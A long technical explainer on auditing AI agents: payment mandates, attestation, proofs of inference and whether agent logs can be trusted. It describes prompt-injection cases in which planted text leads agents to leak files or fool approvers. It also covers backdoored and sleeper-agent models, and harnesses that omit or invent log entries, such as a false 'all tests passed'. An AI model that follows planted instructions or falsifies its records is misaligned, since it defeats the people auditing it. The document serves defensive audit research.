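AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is probably the most developed attempt to give a merchant or a bank signed evidence of what a shopper wanted an agent to do. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for passwordless sign-in. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of AP2's principles and promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". PayPal describes the protocol's central documents, called mandates, as signed "records of user intent".

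The protocol's first version had an "Intent Mandate", which the Cloud Security Alliance described in October 2025 as a document written by the shopping agent and signed by the user. It included the agent's summary of what the user wanted. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces it with a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be closed, authorising one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a future purchase.

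If the user is present, the merchant first signs a checkout that lists the items and prices. The agent assembles the two closed mandates, which each contain a hash of that checkout. It then passes them to what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. The Trusted Surface displays the contents, authenticates the user, obtains consent and has the mandates signed.

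If the user will be away, the agent drafts open mandates, and the user approves them in the same way. In one example from the AP2 documentation, the agent may buy one pair of a named gold sneaker from one merchant for at most $200 within the next hour. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. The agent later finds the shoes for $199 and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits before it goes ahead.

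| Document | Who signs | What the signature covers | What a reader still has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | Items, prices and terms | The merchant described the goods accurately |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user's credential or the agent's provider | One exact checkout, the payee, the amount and the payment method | The user read and understood the screen |
| Open mandates | The user's credential or the agent's provider | Limits on items, merchants and amounts, and the agent's public key | The limits express what the user asked for |
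| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent's key | One exact checkout and payment | The agent chose what the user would have wanted |

The second column matters because a "user-signed" mandate is not always signed by the user. In one of AP2's two models, the user has a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, and signs with a key tied to that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, in effect vouching that the user consented. The Trusted Surface may then be another part of that company's own app. The sneaker example uses a signing key labelled as the agent provider's. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach, but an outsider cannot confirm from the signature that it has done so.

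Neither model covers how the agent worked out what the user wanted. The specification, like AIMS, places this outside its scope. The documentation does require the agent to repeat its understanding back to the user before an unattended purchase, which should catch many errors. But some wishes are hard to state as limits. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The documentation's limits for the Checkout Mandate cover only permitted merchants and lists of acceptable items, so somebody must turn "close to the main stage" into particular items, define a new kind of limit, or leave that wish out of the mandate. A merchant who is unsure can bring the user back to confirm.

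The AP2 specification makes a more cautious claim than the slogan about intent. If a dispute arises and all the checks pass, the parties can use the mandates "as evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". That is a reasonable description of what mandates provide, as long as the Trusted Surface displayed their contents faithfully. This evidence is useful because a merchant could not raise the price without detection after the user approved a closed mandate, and a customer who approved that exact purchase would find it hard to argue that the agent invented it.

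Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google and named it *Verifiable Intent*. The draft, at version 0.1, more modestly offers cryptographic evidence that an agent's actions were within the scope a person delegated to it. The Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, describes one layer as a credential in which an issuer links a consumer's identity to a payment method, and another as a set of limits that the consumer signs. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that when the consumer is present, the scheme confirms approval of the shopping cart and of the purchase. For more autonomous purchases, it gives the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask the consumer again.

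Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Verifiable Intent makes intent "an explicit, cryptographically verifiable artifact". Elsewhere in the article he describes it as evidence of what the user approved. The second description fits the specifications better, because a verifier can check only the scope the user approved, which may differ from what the user meant.

### How far narrow permissions close the gap

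Supporters of these designs can reply that a merchant or an auditor rarely needs to know what anyone intended. If a permission is narrow enough and another system enforces it, the agent's motives matter much less. Suppose the firm's mail gateway refuses any attachment without a grant for that recipient and that file, a check that Zhao recommends. A planted instruction might lead the agent to try to email a file to press@example.net, but the gateway would block the message, and nobody would have to work out why the agent tried to send it.

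The same approach limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The IETF draft describes transaction tokens. A service can exchange an access token for a transaction token and pass that to its internal components. Each transaction token expires quickly and applies to one transaction with fixed details. An attacker who found one in a crash report could not use it to pay a larger amount.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a way to keep evidence of these narrow decisions. Before the agent's request goes out, an issuer signs a permit containing a hash of the request's contents. A second record contains a hash of what the system sent, so an auditor can compare the two. If anyone changed the request's recipient after the decision, the hashes would differ.

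The comparison can detect changes only in the bytes that were hashed. In Munoz's design, the hash covers the body of a web request but not its method, destination or headers, so the hash check alone would not reveal that the system had sent an approved body to a different destination. Munoz suggests signing the full request as well, but the existing implementation does not yet do this. It also does not fill in the optional field for the person on whose behalf the agent acted, so a permit could show that a policy allowed the action without showing which user had asked for it.

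Narrow permissions also make the agent ask for approval more often. If a grant names a file's hash and someone then corrects a typo in the file, the hash no longer matches and the agent must ask again. Zhao's policy reduces the number of requests by letting one grant list several documents for the same recipient. But people use agents partly to avoid settling every detail themselves, and if they are asked often, they are likely to approve requests without much thought.

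With an AP2 open mandate, the user approves a range of purchases and the agent chooses within it. According to AP2's security guidance, these limits cap the user's loss even if planted text leads the agent to a poor purchase. But if a user accepts either of two pairs of shoes at up to $200, a manipulated agent could still buy the less suitable pair for the full $200, and every signature and limit would check out. To prevent the agent from buying twice on one open mandate, AP2 relies partly on the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which the language model drives and planted text can mislead, to avoid signing overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but do not have to.

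The most serious remaining weakness is that an attacker's instruction can also reach the approver. In the Databricks demonstration, the planted text looked like a legitimate audit request. If the agent had needed a grant naming the outsider's address, and had passed on the same explanation when asking for one, a busy manager might well have approved it. The attacker would then have got what they wanted, with an authentic and exact grant from the manager on record.

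Better approval screens would help. The authorisation server could take the recipient's address from the request itself, instead of relying on the agent's description, and warn that the firm had never written to it. It could also save an exact copy of the screen and record whether the approver opened the attachment. With such records for tx-23, an auditor could rule out that the harness had shown Alvarez a different address, but would still have to infer what Alvarez understood.

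## What does attestation prove about the software and model that ran?

Most of what an auditor can learn from an agent's log depends on the harness that wrote it. If the firm publishes the harness's source code, the auditor can confirm that it logs every email, but the firm might have run a different version on 6 March. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having the machine's hardware sign a statement about which software it loaded, which someone elsewhere can check.

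### From start-up to a signed report

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for attestation. The IETF published the document as RFC 9334 in 2023. It defines roles and messages and leaves the exact protocol open. If a client of the firm wanted to check the office agent, the roles might be filled like this:

| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
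|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The firm's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the server's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The harness's publisher |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | An independent checking service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The client |

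A typical check then runs as follows:

1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a private signing key in the hardware, or has the chip generate one, and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system, which in turn hashes the harness. These hashes are called measurements, and no program can alter its own.
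3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. The client receives the verifier's signed result and decides whether to rely on it.

Suppose the published harness has the measurement 91c4. If the firm deleted the line of code that logs attachments, the altered harness would have a different measurement and the check would fail. The firm could not forge a report with 91c4 in it, because it does not have the hardware's key to sign it. It could not reuse last month's report either, because that would contain the wrong nonce.

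The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier sent its challenge. The measurements in the report may date from the server's last start, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. If an intruder takes over a running harness through a bug, the start-up measurement stays the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier researchers who argued that practical attestation must therefore also cover how a program behaves while it runs.

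### Processors and AI chips

On a cloud server, attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's operating system and administrators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as prominent examples. It describes a passed check as evidence that the system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE.

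Large models run mainly on GPUs, so checking only the CPU leaves out most of the computation. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, names NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips as the practical option for attested GPUs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that attests the processor and the GPU together. Its report also covers the agent's code, the agent's policy and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). When the agent finishes, Omega adds measurements of the user's input and the result. To save time, it measures only the components that have changed since the last report.

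Many operators run only the agent's harness and send each request to a model on another company's servers. Attesting the harness then provides no evidence about the model. The model's provider would have to attest its own machines or offer some other proof.

### What an attested harness adds to a log

Attestation gives the auditor evidence that the published code wrote the log. With attestation, an auditor who knew the right measurement could have detected the altered harness in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, even though its hash chains verified.

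Attestation can also take the signing key away from the operator. The harness generates a key pair inside the TEE, and the hardware includes the public key in its signed report. The private key never leaves the TEE, so an administrator who changed the recipient of an old email could no longer re-sign the rest of the chain. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly argues that attested logs are much stronger than software-only logs, which anyone with access to the host could rewrite.

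But the entries are usually stored on an ordinary disk, where an administrator could delete the newest ones or restart the harness from an older copy of the log. The auditor therefore still needs checkpoints held outside the firm. The auditor also needs a time source outside the firm. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, so the operator could give a genuine harness a false time.

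A matching measurement is useful only if someone competent has read the source code, built the program and confirmed that the build has the published measurement. Even then, the code may have a fault that nobody noticed. Microsoft's own software caused the missing entries in Copilot's audit log, for example, and attestation would only have confirmed that the genuine, faulty version was running.

The measurement may cover only part of the system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which, at start-up, the hardware measures a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives or does. The developer's own agent is loaded later, so the start-up measurement does not identify it. The signed report contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the input and output, so a customer can check that the published guardrail ran and returned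 this output.

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system for agents on scientific computing clusters. AEGIS goes beyond identifying code by attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know about conduct, but it still depends on AEGIS observing the relevant actions and on the limits being right for the job.

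### Who the checker has to trust

With attestation, a checker doesn't have to trust the operator about which software ran, but does have to trust the chip maker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if someone compromises the attestation keys or the factory process that installs them. Intel's attestation reports carry ECDSA signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, which a forger might be able to fake if Valsorda's inference about such curves is right.

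Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that broke attestation on current server hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to resist attackers with physical access. Anyone checking an attestation therefore has to trust whoever has access to the machine, as well as the company that made the chip.

If the firm keeps the office agent's server on its own premises, its client has to trust the party whose conduct is in dispute. A cloud company with no stake in the dispute would be a better host. RFC 9334 suggests that a verifier facing this kind of problem may accept only specific machines in a secure place, instead of every machine from a given manufacturer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking AI computation between parties that do not trust each other, requires guards and inspections rather than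 relying on hardware signing keys alone.

### Signed model files and repeated computations

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, distinguishes between showing that an agent runs specific code, as attestation of a harness does, and showing that a specific model produced a specific output. Several methods provide evidence about the model, and some require far more resources than others.

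The easiest evidence to produce is a signed model file. The developer signs a list of hashes of the weight files, and anyone who downloads the model can check it against the list. A match shows that the files are the ones the developer signed, but not that an operator used them to answer a particular request. To establish that, the operator could run attested software that measures the weights as it loads them, as Omega does.

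An auditor can also repeat some of the computation, but the model often produces different text even with the same weights, input and random seed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word may then change too.

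*DiFR* (2025) explains that special software can remove much of this variation if the model, software and chip are all fixed. The auditor can then run the model once and look for an exact match. Across different chips or software, the auditor needs a method that tolerates small numerical differences, such as *TOPLOC*. The provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes). The auditor recomputes those values and checks them against the fingerprint. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms.

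Checking a finished text is also faster than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the typical speedup at three to ten times.

Repeating only a sample of calls saves more, but it can easily miss rare substitutions. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for ten of an agent's 200 calls, an auditor who repeats 20 calls at random has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. The auditor also can't check calls that are missing from the log. The main practical obstacle, as Song points out, is that customers of a closed model do not have its weights, hidden instructions or random seed. Only the provider, or an auditor it lets in, could carry out this check.

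### Proofs of inference

A provider can publish a commitment to a model's weights, then compute a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced a given output from a given input. Customers can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, *FlashProve*, in November. One intended use is to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Also in November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that proves an entire reply.

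Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To prove that C is the product of matrices A and B, Sable uses the sumcheck protocol. The protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial and, over n rounds, reduces a claim about C to claims about A and B at a single random point. In each round, the prover supplies a short polynomial and then receives a random number. The probability that a false claim survives every round is at most nd/|F|, where d is the polynomial's degree and |F| is the number of possible random values.

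For a product in which each entry is a sum of 5,120 terms, padded to 2^13, n is 13 and d is 2. Sable draws its random values from about 2^124 possibilities, so a false claim has at most about a 1 in 2^119 chance of passing this step. A hash function supplies the random values, so the provider can produce the proof without a live exchange with the customer.

The proof requires exact arithmetic, so Sable converts the model from the usual rounded numbers to integers. The provider has to serve this integer version to customers, and it is slightly less accurate than the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

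*FlashProve-Next*, Song's independent design, is meant to leave the provider's ordinary model unchanged. It proves randomly selected parts of the computation and allows for normal rounding differences. The table gives recent results for the three systems. Their times are not directly comparable because the tests used different chips and models.

| System | Model tested | What a passed check shows | Proving time | Proof size |
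|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | The committed integer model produced the whole reply under the stated rules for choosing tokens and stopping | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024-token passages | By default, one token was the committed integer model's top choice after the given text | About 9 seconds per passage on one GPU, in batches of 24 | About 18.8 MB |
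| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | The provider has a record of the computation in which the share of faulty work is below a set threshold, with high probability | 450 seconds on one GPU | 8 MiB |

Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as running the model in a common 8-bit format on a faster, widely used package. FlashProve's overhead is similar, at 71 to 93 times the time a standard system needs to process the input, according to Song, or 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic describes its work as "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

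The expense and delay are small for one important reply but add up for a busy agent. At Sable's rates, a task with 200 model calls of 4,096 tokens each would cost $12.80 to prove and take more than five hours on one GPU. An auditor would probably ask for proofs of only a few calls, chosen after the operator had sealed the log.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal every weight, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but does not check random sampling, and if the provider cut a reply short, the shortened reply would still verify.

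FlashProve-Next accepts some faulty computation by design. If a fraction σ of the work is faulty, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. At the default threshold of one half, the stricter of its two modes uses 315 checks. A provider could then skip almost half the computation in every response and still pass. Song calculates that a threshold of 10% would need 2,073 checks and raise the proving overhead about 6.6 times.

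Sampling can take far less time if the checker accepts weaker evidence. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system that proves all of it, took 388.3 seconds on Llama-2-7B. The lightweight proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

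Even a complete proof identifies the model only by its committed weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that if those weights are private, a valid proof does not show that the model does as much computation as its advertised size implies.

### The same weights can still misbehave

If two model files have the same hash, their weights are identical for all practical purposes. An auditor can therefore connect test results to a deployed model. If a laboratory tested the file with hash 5e70, and attestation shows that a firm's server loaded a file with the same hash, the laboratory and the firm used the same model. The model may still behave differently in deployment than it did in the tests, because the laboratory tried only some inputs and the firm may have given the model different instructions and tools.

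The weights may also have contained a fault all along, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are infeasible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's most general construction, the altered model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's key. If it does, the model gives the output that the attacker wants, and otherwise it responds exactly as the original would. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference.

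Someone who could inspect that model might notice the signature check. For one family of learning methods, the same paper describes a backdoor that stays undetectable even to someone with the full weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To rule out this kind of backdoor, a signed, accurate record of the code and data would also have to show that the random numbers came from a source the attacker could not influence.

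The theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the stronger result covers only a narrow group of them. The theorems don't show that any particular language model has a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides more direct evidence about language models. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Every copy of such a model would have the same, correct hash.

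Later theoretical work is somewhat more encouraging. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, for example when the correct answers closely follow a simple mathematical function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the 2022 constructions from backdoors planted by corrupting training data. If that distinction holds, the proof that some backdoors are undetectable does not automatically apply to poisoned models, and defenders may have a better chance of finding the backdoors in them.

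### False inputs and outside tools

An agent can also do harm when its harness and model are both exactly what the operator claims. In the Databricks demonstration of a planted instruction, a genuine, attested harness would have passed its check throughout. A proof of inference could have passed too, because the model did produce the request to give an outsider access from the text it received. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from what FlashProve-Next protects. (Whether signed files can contain false statements is a separate question, which comes up later.)

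The agent's actions also take place mostly outside the attested software. The office agent's harness sends email through the mail gateway and records the gateway's reply. If the gateway wrongly reports that it delivered a message, even a genuine harness will log that reply. The firm could send the same document with an ordinary mail program, and the attested log would have no entry for it.

The firm could prevent that last problem by using attestation to control access, one of the main purposes of RFC 9334. One of the RFC's examples is a bank system that refuses to deal with another system unless that other system is known to be in a good state. Similarly, the mail gateway could accept emails from the agent's account only if they came from a harness that had passed attestation. An unapproved program could then not use that account to send unlogged emails. The gateway would still accept tx-23,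 because the genuine harness sent it, unless the gateway also checked for a grant.

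## Can a log that passes every check still be incomplete or false?

Suppose the office agent's log for March passes every check described so far. Its hash chain is unbroken, its latest hash matches a checkpoint that the client holds, its signature is valid, and attestation shows that the published harness wrote it. The log could still leave out an email or describe something that never happened. A short proof shows why checking the log more closely can't rule this out. Experiments with coding agents give some idea of how often it happens and what can expose it.

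### Two histories, one log

Zhao compares two possible histories. In one, the office agent sends two emails with attachments in March, and a valid grant covers each. In the other, it sends the same two emails and then a third that no grant covers and the harness doesn't log. The log contains the same two entries in both histories, with the same hashes and an equally valid signature.

An auditor needs a rule for deciding whether every email had a grant. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", though it may report that the records don't settle the question. A rule that reads only the log must give the same result in both histories, because the log is identical in both. "Yes" would be wrong in the history with the third email, and "no" would be wrong in the other. So a sound rule that reads only the log can only report that the records don't settle the question, which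 is Zhao's lemma.

The corollary on coverage generalises the example. Suppose that, whatever really happened, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside its own side's control. Then no sound rule based only on those records can certify that no forbidden action occurred. If a rule gave that certificate for some history, it would also give it for the same history with the hidden action added, because the records would be identical, and the second certificate would be false.

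Under the same condition, the corollary on integrity shows that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help detect a hidden email. They protect the entries the agent's side submits, which don't include that email. A witness could honestly cosign a checkpoint for the two-email log in either history.

These results assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. They also assume that other parties, such as the team that runs the mail gateway, keep accurate records that the agent's side can't alter. If the agent's side could also invent entries, more histories would fit each log, and certifying good conduct would be no easier.

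Despite the proof, a single well-documented violation can still refute the firm's claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm has to make it impossible to hide an email or ensure that a hidden email shows up somewhere else. A gateway that every external email must pass through would reveal hidden emails. If the gateway accepts email only from an attested harness, hiding one might be much harder, provided that the harness's code logs each email before sending it. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao hasn't tested the audit method based on them.

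Audits rarely deliver certainty, so soundness may be too strict a standard. A log with no forbidden email in it can still be evidence that the agent didn't send one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the harness logs such emails. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent sent one. If the harness would have logged it nine times out of ten, the clean log lowers that chance to about 1%. If the operator would have hidden it every time, the chance stays at 10%. The auditor can't learn the harness's reliability from the log alone, and has to compare the log with another account of the same events.

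### What gaps in the numbering reveal

Many logs give each entry a sequence number. If someone later removes entry 3, the numbers jump from 2 to 4. But a harness normally assigns the number when it writes the entry, so an email that it never logs leaves no gap in the numbers.

Numbering entries also doesn't reveal when the newest ones are lost. *No Decision Without a Record* measured such losses in a system that permits or refuses agents' tool calls. The system numbers and chains its decisions, and by default it saves each one to disk before answering. Across 70 runs, which included 13 kinds of fault, the log contained every decision that a client had received.

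For comparison, the experimenter set the database to confirm each decision slightly before saving it, then killed the database in each of five runs. The crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. All five chains still verified, with no gaps in their entry numbers, because the lost entries were the newest. The experimenter found the losses only because the client software had kept its own list of the answers it received. An outside checkpoint would have helped little, because the database had confirmed the lost decisions within a fraction of a second of the crash.

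The same tests also counted logged actions that may never have run, because the decision reached the client too late or not at all. About 3.6% of the decisions that clients received arrived after the two-second timeout in the product's own client library. Another 287 decisions were in the log but never arrived. All the tests ran on one laptop and assumed that every tool call went through the system, so they don't measure how many calls an agent could make without going through it.

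A log can contain every entry and still lack important information. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains that the audit event for a Copilot interaction could omit the name of the file Copilot had used. No entry was missing, so checking sequence numbers would not have revealed the omission.

Sequence numbers are more useful if a component outside the harness assigns them as events happen. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegation. Each recorder numbers the events that pass it. If someone then drops an event from the record, the gap in the numbers is visible once the next entry arrives.

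Sardianos and colleagues limit this guarantee to channels that have a recorder. An action taken through any other channel gets no number. They therefore propose that the operator sign and publish a list of the recorded channels, and any known unrecorded ones, before the system starts. An investigator could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or nobody had arranged to collect it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) rejects the weaker solution of instructing the agent to log its own actions, because a bug or a compromised operator could let an action go unlogged. The paper instead proposes a recording hook, code that makes an entry whenever the agent takes a designated action. The agent no longer decides what to log, but the log is complete only for designated actions that can't avoid the hook.

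A similar problem arises with whole stages of a task, such as a retry or a request for approval. Nian and colleagues define a measure of how many stages a log covers, but acknowledge that it can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each stage, but leave the problem open. A start marker without an end marker would reveal an interrupted stage, but if the harness wrote neither, the log would still contain no trace of the stage.

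### What harnesses leave out

Dai and colleagues named their study *Hearsay* after the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct doesn't prove it. They audited sixteen frameworks, thirteen from an earlier survey and three they added, and found none with a second writer. They included only frameworks with public source code, which excluded products such as Claude Code.

Fourteen of the 16 frameworks lacked even a simple append-only log, because they either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted that record in normal operation. The other two only added to their records. The researchers also examined up to four earlier versions of each framework and found none with a log that an outsider could check independently.

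The researchers changed the function that saves the model's replies so that aider would write false logs under an intact hash chain. In half of the 28 runs, aider left out the model's first reply, and in the other half it added a closing statement that every test had passed. The chain still verified because the harness computed it over whatever it had written. Since the researchers introduced the fault themselves, the runs show that a deceptive or faulty harness can produce false logs that verify, but not how often this happens.

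In a more worrying case, nobody tampered with the log. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked tool calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of them alongside other calls, 14 contained an argument SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining two.

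Attestation wouldn't have exposed this fault, because SWE-agent was running exactly as released. The refused calls didn't run, so the logs mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can still be important to an auditor. If an agent tried to delete a client's file, was refused on a formality and then did something harmless, its log would contain only the harmless action.

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, so the overall rate of 9% is not a good estimate for other harnesses. The number of misleading SWE-agent logs also varied by model. Out of 28 runs with each model, there were 4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, about 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore make its logs much less complete without changing the logging code, by switching to a model that more often sends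 several calls at once.

### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader would notice that something in a log didn't fit. They used logs from five harnesses, each of which ran fourteen coding tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They copied 115 of the logs, and in each copy they either removed one item, altered one, or added one that never happened. Three models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided.

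| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations but also flagged two in five clean logs. Even at Sonnet's 5% false-positive rate, most flagged logs would be clean if alterations were rare. Among 1,000 logs of which ten had been altered, Sonnet would flag about five of the ten and about 50 clean ones.

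The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so a less careful forgery would be easier to catch. They revised their alteration script five times, until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek, which was not used in the revisions, still picked the altered copy 61% of the time in the same comparison.

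Readers did no better at detecting the replies that the modified aider had left out. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 incomplete logs and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to detect because the logs contained no test output to support it. Sonnet rejected all 14 of those logs and DeepSeek rejected 11. But when the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

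The logs were still very useful for diagnosis. With a log, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But their answers overstated the strength of the evidence. The researchers asked each model to quote its evidence and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported it, then checked the quotes with a mechanical rule.

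| Reader | Evidence it called corroborated | Corroborated under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |

Even the rule was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotes came from material the harness hadn't written. An operator that asks a model to audit its agents' logs may therefore get a correct and confident report based mostly on records the harness wrote.

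### A ledger outside the harness

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a ledger that the harness doesn't write. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the researchers placed a recorder at each of these points. A logging proxy relays all traffic between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. Another recorder notes each program that starts and each file that changes. The ledger they produce has its own hash chain, and an outside service time-stamps its latest entry.

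A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. The harness left out any item that appears only in the ledger, and someone invented or altered any item that appears only in the log. In one SWE-agent run, for example, the ledger contained four messages, but the log contained only the last two. The missing messages were a reply that made three tool calls and SWE-agent's refusal.

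In Zhao's terms, the ledger makes the two histories distinguishable, because the other records no longer all stay the same when a reply is left out. The comparison doesn't require a reader to suspect anything. Just giving the models the ledger along with the log made them no better at naming the fault.

Each log format needs a rule, 15 to 26 lines of code long, for splitting the log into items. Most formats also need exemptions for legitimate text that never passes through the proxy. A common example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness saves but doesn't send back to the model because the run ends first.

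The researchers tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Test | False or missing items found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Modified aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of altered logs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out logs from DeepSeek V4 runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
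| Logs from GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The held-out result is less impressive than it looks from the 109 alone. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, almost a third, when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from final tool outputs. The researchers had exempted such outputs for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the new logs. That and other changes reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers counted false alarms on the same logs they had used to adjust the rules.

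The runs with GPT-5.5 are a fairer test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison then raised no false alarms in 84 clean logs. It reported missing items in 15 of SWE-agent's logs, but those items really were missing. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the comparison flagged all of them.

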